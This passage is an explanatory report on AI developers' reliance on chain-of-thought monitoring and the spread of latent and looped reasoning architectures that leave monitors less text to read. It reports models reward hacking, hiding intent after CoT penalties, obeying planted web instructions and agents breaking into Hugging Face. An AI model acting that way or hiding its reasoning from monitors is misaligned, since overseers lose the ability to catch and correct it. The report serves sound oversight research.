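# Uneven dependence on chain-of-thought monitoring among AI developers, and the spread of latent reasoning

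## Readable reasoning, latent reasoning and the claim that monitoring deters a switch

Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring means supervising an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The reader, usually another model but sometimes a person, looks for signs of misbehaviour such as an intent to cheat. Researchers can also have a model carry out several steps of computation in its internal vectors without writing readable text in between, which they call latent reasoning. A developer that adopts latent reasoning loses some or all of the text its monitors could read. Whether that loss deters developers, and which ones, depends partly on how latent-reasoning models compute and partly on who builds them.

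### How a reasoning model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and updates every vector. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does, and training adjusts them. Nearly all leading models use a stack design called the transformer.

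A forward pass is one trip up the stack. *Reflections on Neuralese* explains that at the top, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token from that distribution. The software then adds the token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

The number of layers in a model limits how much it can do in a single pass. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, for the current token and for earlier ones, but not what the layers above it have computed. Counting each layer as one step, a model with *L* layers can therefore chain together at most *L* steps that each depend on the one before, however long the prompt. Writing a token gets around this limit because the output of the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. A model that writes *T* tokens before its answer can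 chain together roughly *L* × (*T* + 1) steps. For example, a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform about 60,000 steps in sequence, compared with 60 if it writes none.

Around 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models answered hard questions better when prompted to work step by step. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was an early example, write out their steps because their developers trained them to. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the results.

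The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference reasoning makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the clues that didn't fit. A reasoning model worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Reasoning uses more computing power when the model is run, and some chains of thought repeat themselves at length without making progress.

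Text is also an inefficient medium for reasoning. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of a chain of thought consists of glue words like "the" and "is", and that the model collapses a rich vector into one token after every forward pass. Latent reasoning keeps more of the computation in vectors, for instance by running the same layers several times for each token (recurrent depth). If that produces the same answers with less computing power, developers have a commercial reason to want it, whatever they think of monitoring.

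### How the text became a safety tool

Developers adopted chains of thought because they improved performance. Any use for oversight was a by-product, though researchers noticed it early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper, made the fullest case for protecting that use.

Their argument starts from how reasoning models are trained. When an ordinary model is prompted to reason aloud, its reasoning reflects the same training as the rest of its output, which favours text that looks helpful and harmless. In a reasoning model, reinforcement learning mostly scores the final answer without directly scoring the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things that training would penalise in an answer, including a plan to misbehave. An automated monitor can flag suspicious reasoning, and the developer can then block the action,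 substitute a safer one or investigate further.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect incriminating reasoning to appear in the text, one considerably stronger than the other. One is necessity. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, would take planning, and planning takes working memory. In a transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, for the reason given above. Models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a strong habit of using words in their ordinary sense. The paper calls the combination the "externalized reasoning property", which means that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. A follow-up, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*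 (October 2025), rests on the same premise.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that a model tends to think aloud even on tasks it could manage silently. Reading this reasoning has already exposed real misbehaviour. Models that went on to exploit a flaw in their scoring, or to tamper with data, had first written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". One that obeyed instructions planted in a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. But a model with some incentive to hide its reasoning might lose this propensity. Korbak and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the success so far came from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because only necessity offers any assurance against a model that would prefer to hide its reasoning.

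A model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see the harmful part either. The model might write out the harmless part of a hard computation and do the rest silently. Some dangerous acts need very little reasoning, and the paper leaves open whether the gravest harms require much of it. The paper therefore recommends CoT monitoring as an addition to other safety methods and warns against taking comfort from a clean-looking transcript. Monitoring still seems worth having as an extra layer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI is an interested party, but it has little incentive to overrate a safeguard that constrains its own choice of architecture.

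The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile", and its authors list four ways to lose it:

- Much heavier reinforcement learning could pull the text away from legible English, because a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.
- CoT grading, meaning rewards or penalties for the content of the chain of thought, could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and no longer reflects how it decides.
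- Pressure can leak in indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please may also train the reasoning to please.
- New architectures could let models do long reasoning in their internal vectors.

A developer can counter the training problems by changing how it trains. Architecture goes deeper, because it removes the necessity on which the stronger half of the argument stands. A model that can take thousands of dependent steps without writing has no need to write any of them down, even if nobody ever trained it to hide anything. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to such architectures "probably most worrying". The position paper does raise the possibility of hybrid designs that reason partly in vectors and keep some of the text, and it treats the amount of monitorability that would survive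 as an open research question. (Monitorability is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what it can see.)

Korbak and colleagues' recommendations to developers are fairly mild. They say developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) and weigh those results when deciding what to train and deploy. A developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and should then document its decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, goes a little further. It advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning until researchers can read internal vectors about as well as they now read text. It calls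 the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning, but a developer could still decide that the pros outweigh it.

The position paper has 41 authors. Just over half gave one of three companies as their affiliation: eleven Google DeepMind, six OpenAI (including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki) and five Anthropic. Six more came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and most of the rest from safety organisations and universities, with one author each from Meta, Amazon and two smaller firms. Four other people endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nobody on either list gave xAI, Mistral or a Chinese laboratory as an affiliation, though the paper cites DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among its examples of reasoning models. These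 absences are weak evidence of what those developers think, because the signatories spoke for themselves and not for their employers, and author lists tend to follow personal networks. They are still consistent with concern for readable reasoning being concentrated in a few companies.

### The claim

If only some developers care about chain-of-thought monitoring, only some have a reason to protect it. The closest published argument, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, doesn't go that far. The paper describes a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable architectures, but each developer fears losing ground to a competitor whose models reason more efficiently in vectors. How hard this is to solve depends on what the paper calls the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer loses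 by keeping its models' reasoning readable, compared with the benefit to society.

No one knows how much efficiency developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the co-authors, reports estimates from a miscellaneous sample of technical safety people. Their median estimate was that latent reasoning would be ten times more efficient by the time of artificial general intelligence, but the answers varied hugely. The co-author guessed that readable reasoning would probably lose out if it were more than about three times less efficient. These are guesses about systems that did not yet exist, and they are mainly useful for showing how widely serious opinion varied.

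Delaney and colleagues treat developers as facing broadly the same temptation. A sharper claim divides them by what they have already built:

1. A developer that has built CoT monitoring loses something when it switches to latent reasoning. It must replace the monitors, along with any safety procedures that rely on them. This is a switching cost, and it discourages the switch.
2. A developer that never built such monitoring has little of this kind to lose.
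3. Latent reasoning may therefore arrive through the developers that do not monitor, even if those that do would rather hold off.

OpenAI, for example, clearly has something at stake. It has published evaluations of monitorability, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal" of the company's research.

This argument could fail in several ways. Losing a monitor may be a real drawback but too small to prevent a switch. If the tenfold guess were close to right, few companies would forgo the gain to keep a monitor. The loss may also be only partial, if a hybrid model leaves enough text for monitors to work with. Developers without monitors may value readable reasoning for other purposes, such as finding out why a model failed or producing examples to train a smaller one.

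The argument's weakest step is the inference that the developers with the least to lose from switching will switch first. A developer also needs to expect some gain, and it needs the researchers and computing power to make an unproven architecture work at full scale. The richest laboratories have most of these resources, and they also built the monitors. So even if monitoring gives developers more to lose by switching, its heaviest users may still switch first.

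If a developer with extensive monitoring moves early to latent reasoning, the deterrent either failed or was weaker than the attraction, which counts against the prediction about who goes first. If a developer without monitoring moves shortly afterwards, that is weaker support than it might seem for the claim that monitoring deters a switch, because imitation alone would produce the same sequence.

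### Closed developers, open-weight developers and fast followers

A closed frontier developer keeps its model's weights private and sells access through an app or an API. The model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can collect and monitor the chain of thought from every session. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly work this way.

An open-weight developer publishes the weights for others to run and modify. It cannot recall a model after release, and it does not see what happens on other people's machines. Any monitoring there falls to the downstream deployer, the organisation that runs or builds on a model it did not train. For example, Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the bank Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Revolut's own servers.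 An open-weight developer therefore has less opportunity to monitor, and so perhaps less reason to build the tools, which gives the claim a structural basis independent of how much a company cares about safety. Such a developer can still read the reasoning its model produces in training, in internal use and in any paid service it runs.

A fast follower reaches the leaders' capabilities some months later, often by adopting their methods. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because the teacher must already be there, but it spreads capabilities cheaply, sometimes from closed models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

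American companies tend to be closed and leading, and Chinese ones open and following, but release policy and position in the race are separate matters. An open-weight developer may lead, at least in a particular technique, and a closed developer may spend years catching up. Release policy can also change from one model to the next. Xataka reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model, then published them under a licence that requires a security review from very large providers. Until it releases the weights, a developer in Z.ai's position has the same view of its model's reasoning as a closed developer. In the United States, Nvidia and Microsoft have been arguing for open weights.

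The claim depends on whether a given developer reads its models' reasoning, and labels such as "open-weight" and "Chinese" don't settle that. They are at best proxies for "does not monitor", and how good they are as proxies has to be established from each developer's record.

Events in September and November 2026 tested the claim. They concerned the architectures of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Z.ai's GLM-5.4. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered GPT-6 Astra, and Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) covered GLM-5.4.

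## How a model reasons without writing it down

Recurrent depth, which GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.4 drew attention to, is one way to have a model reason in vectors. Designs for this differ in what they send back to the bottom of the stack of layers for further processing, which determines how much of the reasoning has to appear as text.

An ordinary model sends back only the token it has just written. Let *h*ₜ be the vector that leaves the top layer at position *t*, *x*ₜ the vector that enters the bottom layer there, and *e*ₜ the vector that stands for the token just written (its embedding). The update rule is then

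*x*ₜ = *e*ₜ

Each token can carry very little information. In a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a token carries at most 16 bits, while the vector the model computes it from, *h*ₜ₋₁, typically holds thousands of numbers.

### Replacing the token with a vector

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the token out of the loop. Their method, developed largely at Meta, goes by the name Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A Coconut model has a language mode, in which it writes tokens as usual, and a latent mode, in which the top-layer vector becomes the next input directly:

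*x*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁

Special markers open and close the latent mode. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the number of latent steps in advance, and the model went back to writing after completing them.

A CoT monitor has no text to read while the model is in latent mode, though researchers can still probe the vectors. When Hao and colleagues translated the first latent step of a maths problem into its most likely tokens, these often matched intermediate values in the calculation. On a logic task, they cut the latent reasoning short and made the model continue in words. The probabilities suggested that it had been considering several options at once. In one example, the option with the highest probability after one latent step (0.33) was not on the path with the highest probability after two (0.87). These results are encouraging, but they come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that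 took about six latent steps per question, so they are little evidence of whether researchers could read thousands of steps in a frontier model.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the token and puts the loop inside the forward pass. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the usual stack of distinct layers with one block that the model applies repeatedly. If *H*ₖ holds the vectors for every position after *k* rounds, then

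*H*ₖ = *F*(*H*ₖ₋₁ + *M*ₖ)

where *F* first moves information between positions and then transforms each position separately, and *M*ₖ tells the block which position and round it is working on. The researchers also tried a version that could stop early at some positions and continue at others. On a set of question-answering tasks, it used an average of 2.3 rounds when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.

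Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a much larger looped model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens of training text. Huginn has a two-layer prelude *P*, a four-layer core *R* and a two-layer coda *C*. To produce a token from the text so far, it does the following:

1. The prelude turns the text into vectors: *e* = *P*(text).
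2. The software fills a starting state *s*₀ with random numbers.
3. The core updates the state *r* times: *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁).
4. The coda turns the final state into probabilities for the next token: *p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

The core receives *e* again on every round, which helps keep the process stable. Huginn still writes ordinary text, so a monitor can read every token but none of the rounds of computation that produced it. A looped model that also writes a chain of thought is a hybrid. It does more computation per token but still relies on text for long chains of reasoning. Geiping and colleagues present looping as compatible with written reasoning.

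Attempts to read the loop itself have had little success. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's intermediate states during arithmetic and found little sign of orderly step-by-step reasoning, though the methods could have missed it. Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* trained probes (small classifiers that read a property off internal vectors) on a looped model with 2.3 million parameters. The task's input sometimes leaked the reward. The probes scored perfectly at every loop depth, but a probe that saw only the input also scored perfectly, so the probes on the loop may have detected the leak rather than anything about the model's reasoning. A result from such a small model can't settle whether probes will work on large ones, but it shows how easily someone could mistake an accurate probe for a substitute for chain-of-thought monitoring.

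### Sending back both

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe another kind of hybrid, which writes a token at every step and also returns the top-layer vector:

*x*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(*B* *e*ₜ)

*A* and *B* are grids of learned numbers, σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The old vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through.

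The output looks like any other model's, so a monitor would run on it unchanged. The monitor might still catch a good deal, since the model may keep what Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think aloud. But text is no longer the only route from the top layer to the bottom, so the model does not have to write out a long calculation.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to compare these designs, partly because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. The Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more careful measure, opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token.

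To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path between readable points. Work done in parallel adds no depth. For example, summing 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains. Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

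The figure depends heavily on which steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces many tokens in parallel and refines them over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the states between rounds can't be interpreted, and 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to reduce the room for argument. Under their rule, a written token counts as a readable point if the model learned it from human-understandable material, and if the developer has neither added outputs without such an origin nor turned the tokens into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as roughly

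*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A 60-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, reading 131,072 tokens, comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. They found no open-source CoT model above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years. Here is how their measure treats the designs above:

| Design | What returns to the bottom layer | What a monitor can read | Opaque depth compared with one ordinary pass |
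|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning model | A token | The chain of thought | The same |
| All layers looped *k* times per token | A token | The chain of thought, but not the loops | *k* times |
| Coconut with *n* latent steps | A vector | Text outside the latent mode | *n* times |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | A token and a vector | All the text, though reasoning can bypass it | Grows with every token |

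Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens already performs 1,000 passes in sequence, and a full-bandwidth model performs no more. This is consistent with the last row, which measures something different. In the ordinary model, every pass ends at a readable token that the next pass has to start from, whereas in the full-bandwidth model a vector runs through all 1,000 passes.

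A developer can calculate opaque serial depth before training a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But it doesn't measure whether the model's chain of thought will be useful to a monitor. A chain of thought that turns to gibberish during training still counts as readable under Sheffield and colleagues' rule. They also acknowledge an error in the other direction, attributing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high reading to a flaw in their definition, though they find a similar rise in Kimi-K3, from another Chinese developer, somewhat concerning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, as an additional or alternative measure.

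### Small loops and unbounded ones

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example. Take a model with four layers, and run layers 2 and 3 three times before going on to layer 4. The data pass through

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

which makes 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8 layers of processing. The model has four layers' worth of weights and an effective depth of eight. By the same arithmetic, Huginn's eight layers become 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 when the core runs 32 times.

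How hard a model is to monitor depends mainly on how much it can do before it has to write something. By that measure, the looped model resembles an ordinary one with eight layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is inherently no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. It also offers a guess that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights limits what it can compute.

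Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 dependent steps to work out. The four-layer model has to write about 250 tokens to do it, and the looped version about 125. The looped version gives the monitor half as much text to check, but the model still has to work through the plan in text. If the model can loop any number of times, or feeds back vectors as Coconut does, it can finish the plan without writing anything. The monitor then sees only the answer or the action, and reading more carefully can't make up for the missing text.

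This doesn't make small loops harmless. Sheffield and colleagues note that doubling the depth by looping equals years of growth in ordinary models. The number of loops is also easier to increase than the number of layers, which is fixed in an ordinary model after training. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random while training Huginn so that whoever runs it can choose a higher number later. An assurance that a model loops only two or three times therefore covers the current setting, and anyone relying on it would also want to know what range the developer trained for.

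### What developers gain

Latent reasoning can shorten the text a model has to write. On grade-school maths problems, Hao and colleagues' Coconut model got 34.1% right using 8.2 tokens on average. The same base model got 42.9% right using 25.0 tokens with a written chain of thought, and 16.5% right with no reasoning. On ProsQA, a logic task that the researchers designed to require planning, Coconut was more accurate than the model with a written chain of thought (97.0% against 77.5%) and used fewer tokens (14.2 against 49.4).

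Most of the ProsQA result probably doesn't come from thinking in vectors, because the model still scored 95.5% with the same training schedule and no latent steps. The maths result is better evidence that the vectors themselves help, since removing the latent steps there cut accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%.

Loops also get more computation out of each parameter. Geiping and colleagues report that the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn model keeps improving on reasoning tests up to the computing load of a 50-billion-parameter model. Having fewer parameters also reduces the data that must move between chips during training, which helps developers whose chips have slower connections. However, extra rounds do not store extra knowledge. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* covers a German experiment on a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters. Letting each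 layer repeat up to three times improved the model's maths scores by 22%, and it beat a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation by 6.4%. Looping hardly helped with questions about everyday situations. The researchers warn that larger models, which have more capacity, may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues' hybrid may be the most commercially attractive. At one billion parameters, it matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more computation per token when generating. It also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors.

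The evidence so far, including these results, favours loops as a supplement to the chain of thought rather than a replacement for it, at least in models of Huginn's size. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on the same kind of grade-school maths and found that it did much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on its loops.

### What every developer has to pay

Latent reasoning has technical drawbacks unrelated to monitoring. They can deter even a developer that has never read a chain of thought, and they are much more severe in some designs than in others.

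**Sequential training.** Ordinary training is fast because the correct text already exists, so the model can process every position at once. Coconut's latent steps can't be processed this way, because the model needs each vector to compute the next. Training with *n* latent steps therefore takes *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by running the whole text through the model two or three times, with each pass using the previous pass's vectors, shifted by one position. This multiplies the computation needed for training, so they train normally for most of the run and add the extra passes late. Recurrent depth is easier to train because the model can still process all positions together within each round, but the rounds must run in sequence, and they add delay when the model is in use.

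**Unstable hidden states.** A loop applies the same function to its own output, so small distortions can build up. Wang and colleagues trained a model with at most two passes through the loop, and it became unstable when they ran it for more. When they gave 3% of the training batches a third pass, the model stayed stable through 1,000 passes. They cannot say exactly why three is enough, and some schedules that used less compute failed. Geiping and colleagues could train Huginn at full size only with a particular way of rescaling the vectors in each layer. To save memory, they also sent the training signal back through only the last eight passes.

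**Memory for cached values.** A transformer uses values from earlier tokens to process each new one, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, says that this cache heavily affects the cost of running a model. A standard cache keeps separate values for every layer in every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026), so the four-layer toy model would store eight sets of values per token instead of four.

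Geiping and colleagues proposed saving memory by having different rounds share a slot in the cache. Suppose the sixth round overwrites what the first round stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first round reads the results of the previous token's sixth round. This carries information from late in one token's computation to early in the next without going through the text, and it can happen again at every token. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that opaque depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even if each token gets only a few rounds. So a change that an engineer might make only to save memory can turn a small loop into an unbounded one. For the same reason, a depth figure, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4, is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it covers one token or a whole response.

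Models learn to reason in text partly by imitating people, but nobody has written any reasoning in vectors for them to imitate. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on latent steps from the start, it scored 14.4% on the maths problems, no better than a model that didn't reason. They got it to work by starting with written chains of thought and replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes another method, CODI, which trains a latent model to match the internal states of one that reasons in words. Both methods need readable reasoning for training, which looped models largely avoid because they can learn from ordinary text by predicting the next token.

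**Looping leaves less compute for writing.** Each extra round uses computing power that could have produced more tokens. With a budget of 8,000 layer runs, the toy model can write 2,000 tokens without looping or 1,000 with it, ignoring the extra compute needed to look back over longer text. It performs 8,000 steps in sequence either way, so looping on a fixed budget adds no serial reasoning and only moves some of it out of the text. This helps only if a step taken in vectors is more useful than one that goes through a token. Astral Codex Ten infers that there is some best balance between thinking longer about each token and writing more of them, which would explain why a developer might settle on a few loops even if it did not care about keeping the reasoning readable.

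## What a developer loses by giving up readable reasoning

Every developer that adopts latent reasoning pays the technical costs described above. It may also lose the use of its monitors, and that cost varies much more from one company to another. In simplified form, a developer switches when

*G* + *S* > *M* + *R* + *L*

*G* is the value of the extra capability minus the engineering cost of training the new architecture, and *S* is what the developer saves when it runs the model. *M* is the value of the monitoring it permanently loses, *R* is the cost of replacing the rest of that monitoring, and *L* is the legal and reputational costs. Each term counts only future gains or losses.

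Suppose, using invented numbers, that full latent reasoning would give each of two developers benefits of *G* = 10 and *S* = 5, a total of 15. The developer that monitors heavily would face costs of *M* = 8, *R* = 6 and *L* = 3, a total of 17, so it stays with text. The developer that has never monitored would face costs of *M* = 2, *R* = 0 and *L* = 1, a total of 3, so it switches. If the heavy monitor could instead use a small loop that leaves most of the reasoning in text, with benefits of 5 + 2 = 7 and costs of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, it would do so. The switching cost can therefore deter a developer from full latent reasoning without deterring it from a modest loop. Fortune reported that OpenAI's researchers defended Astra by saying they had limited how far they used looping.

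### Past spending and future value

The money a company has already spent on monitors is a sunk cost. Keeping its architecture won't recover that money, so it doesn't appear in the inequality. The relevant loss is the value of what the monitors would catch in the future, minus the cost of running them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A company that devotes this much computing power to monitoring presumably thinks the benefits justify it. However, the figure covers a system that examines actions and internal activity as well as reasoning, and OpenAI published it a month after a serious security failure, when it had reputational reasons to spend heavily.

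Past investment still affects the decision indirectly. It raises *M*, because a developer with working monitors can keep using them for the running cost alone. It also raises *R* if other safety procedures rely on the monitors, and *L* if the company has made public promises. It has no direct effect on *G*, *S* or any legal duties. Even a developer without monitors has a nonzero *M*, because by giving up readable text it would lose the option of reading it later.

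| What the developer loses | Who bears the loss | How far it depends on past investment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of reward hacking in training | The developer, and later its users | Partly: any developer could use it, but existing monitors make it cheaper |
| Oversight of internal agents | The developer, and outsiders whose systems the agents can reach | Partly, for the same reason |
| Evidence for safety cases | The developer, and anyone relying on its assurances | Little: it depends more on how dangerous the model is |
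| Incident investigation | The developer, victims and outside investigators | Little: it mainly needs stored transcripts |
| Evaluation suites | The developer, and others that use its tests | Mostly sunk, and other developers can use published tests |
| Staff expertise | The developer and the staff | Almost entirely |
| Public commitments | The developer that made them | Entirely |

### Reward hacking and internal agents

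Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as the developer intended. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model reading another model's chain of thought had detected that model subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. When the researchers penalised the model for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent.

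Catching reward hacking is quality control as well as safety work, because training reinforces any cheating that earns a reward. Even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would want to know about it. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives an example. OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed old chains of thought, it found that such cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

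Developers also use AI agents for their own work, sometimes with access to sensitive systems. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses CoT monitoring to look for misbehaviour in its internal agents. If oversight fails, some of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A purely self-interested company would count that harm only to the extent that it expected to pay for it through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, so its *M* is probably smaller than the loss to society.

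### Measuring what the text adds

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in December 2025, tried to measure how much a monitor learns from a chain of thought. It used 13 evaluations, containing 24 test environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
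- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations concern something researchers can check independently, such as whether a model's code cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict the result of that check.

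OpenAI scores monitors with a metric called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 transcripts in which the model cheated and clears 90 of 100 in which the model did not, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average.

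Intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. If a model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the hinted answers in the runs that include it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's flag rate by this proportion and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of those answers as due to the hint therefore scores 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The adjustment avoids penalizing the monitor for not flagging answers that the model would have given anyway.

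OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought were substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitors reading only actions and final outputs. Monitors of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, also improved faster with extra thinking time when they could see its chain of thought. A developer that gives up the text would therefore benefit less from better monitors in future. The exceptions included Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

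OpenAI compared its own models with three outside models that expose their full reasoning. These were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into one of Alibaba's. OpenAI's summary concludes that most frontier reasoning models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, though it doesn't give a score for each model. Because the outside models' reasoning was readable, OpenAI could run the comparison without the other developers' help. If a Chinese laboratory publishes readable reasoning, a monitor can use it even if the laboratory hasn't built one.

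The study also found a trade-off between monitorability and computing power that exists even without a change of architecture. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of training compute. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model needed more computing power to run and gave up a little capability. OpenAI, like Delaney and colleagues, calls this a monitorability tax. Looping a model, like making it larger, probably makes it harder to monitor. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

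Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warns that much larger ones might. It adds that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. The results are good evidence that readable reasoning helps monitors, but they don't show how often a monitor would catch a real attempt to cause harm.

### Tests and the people who run them

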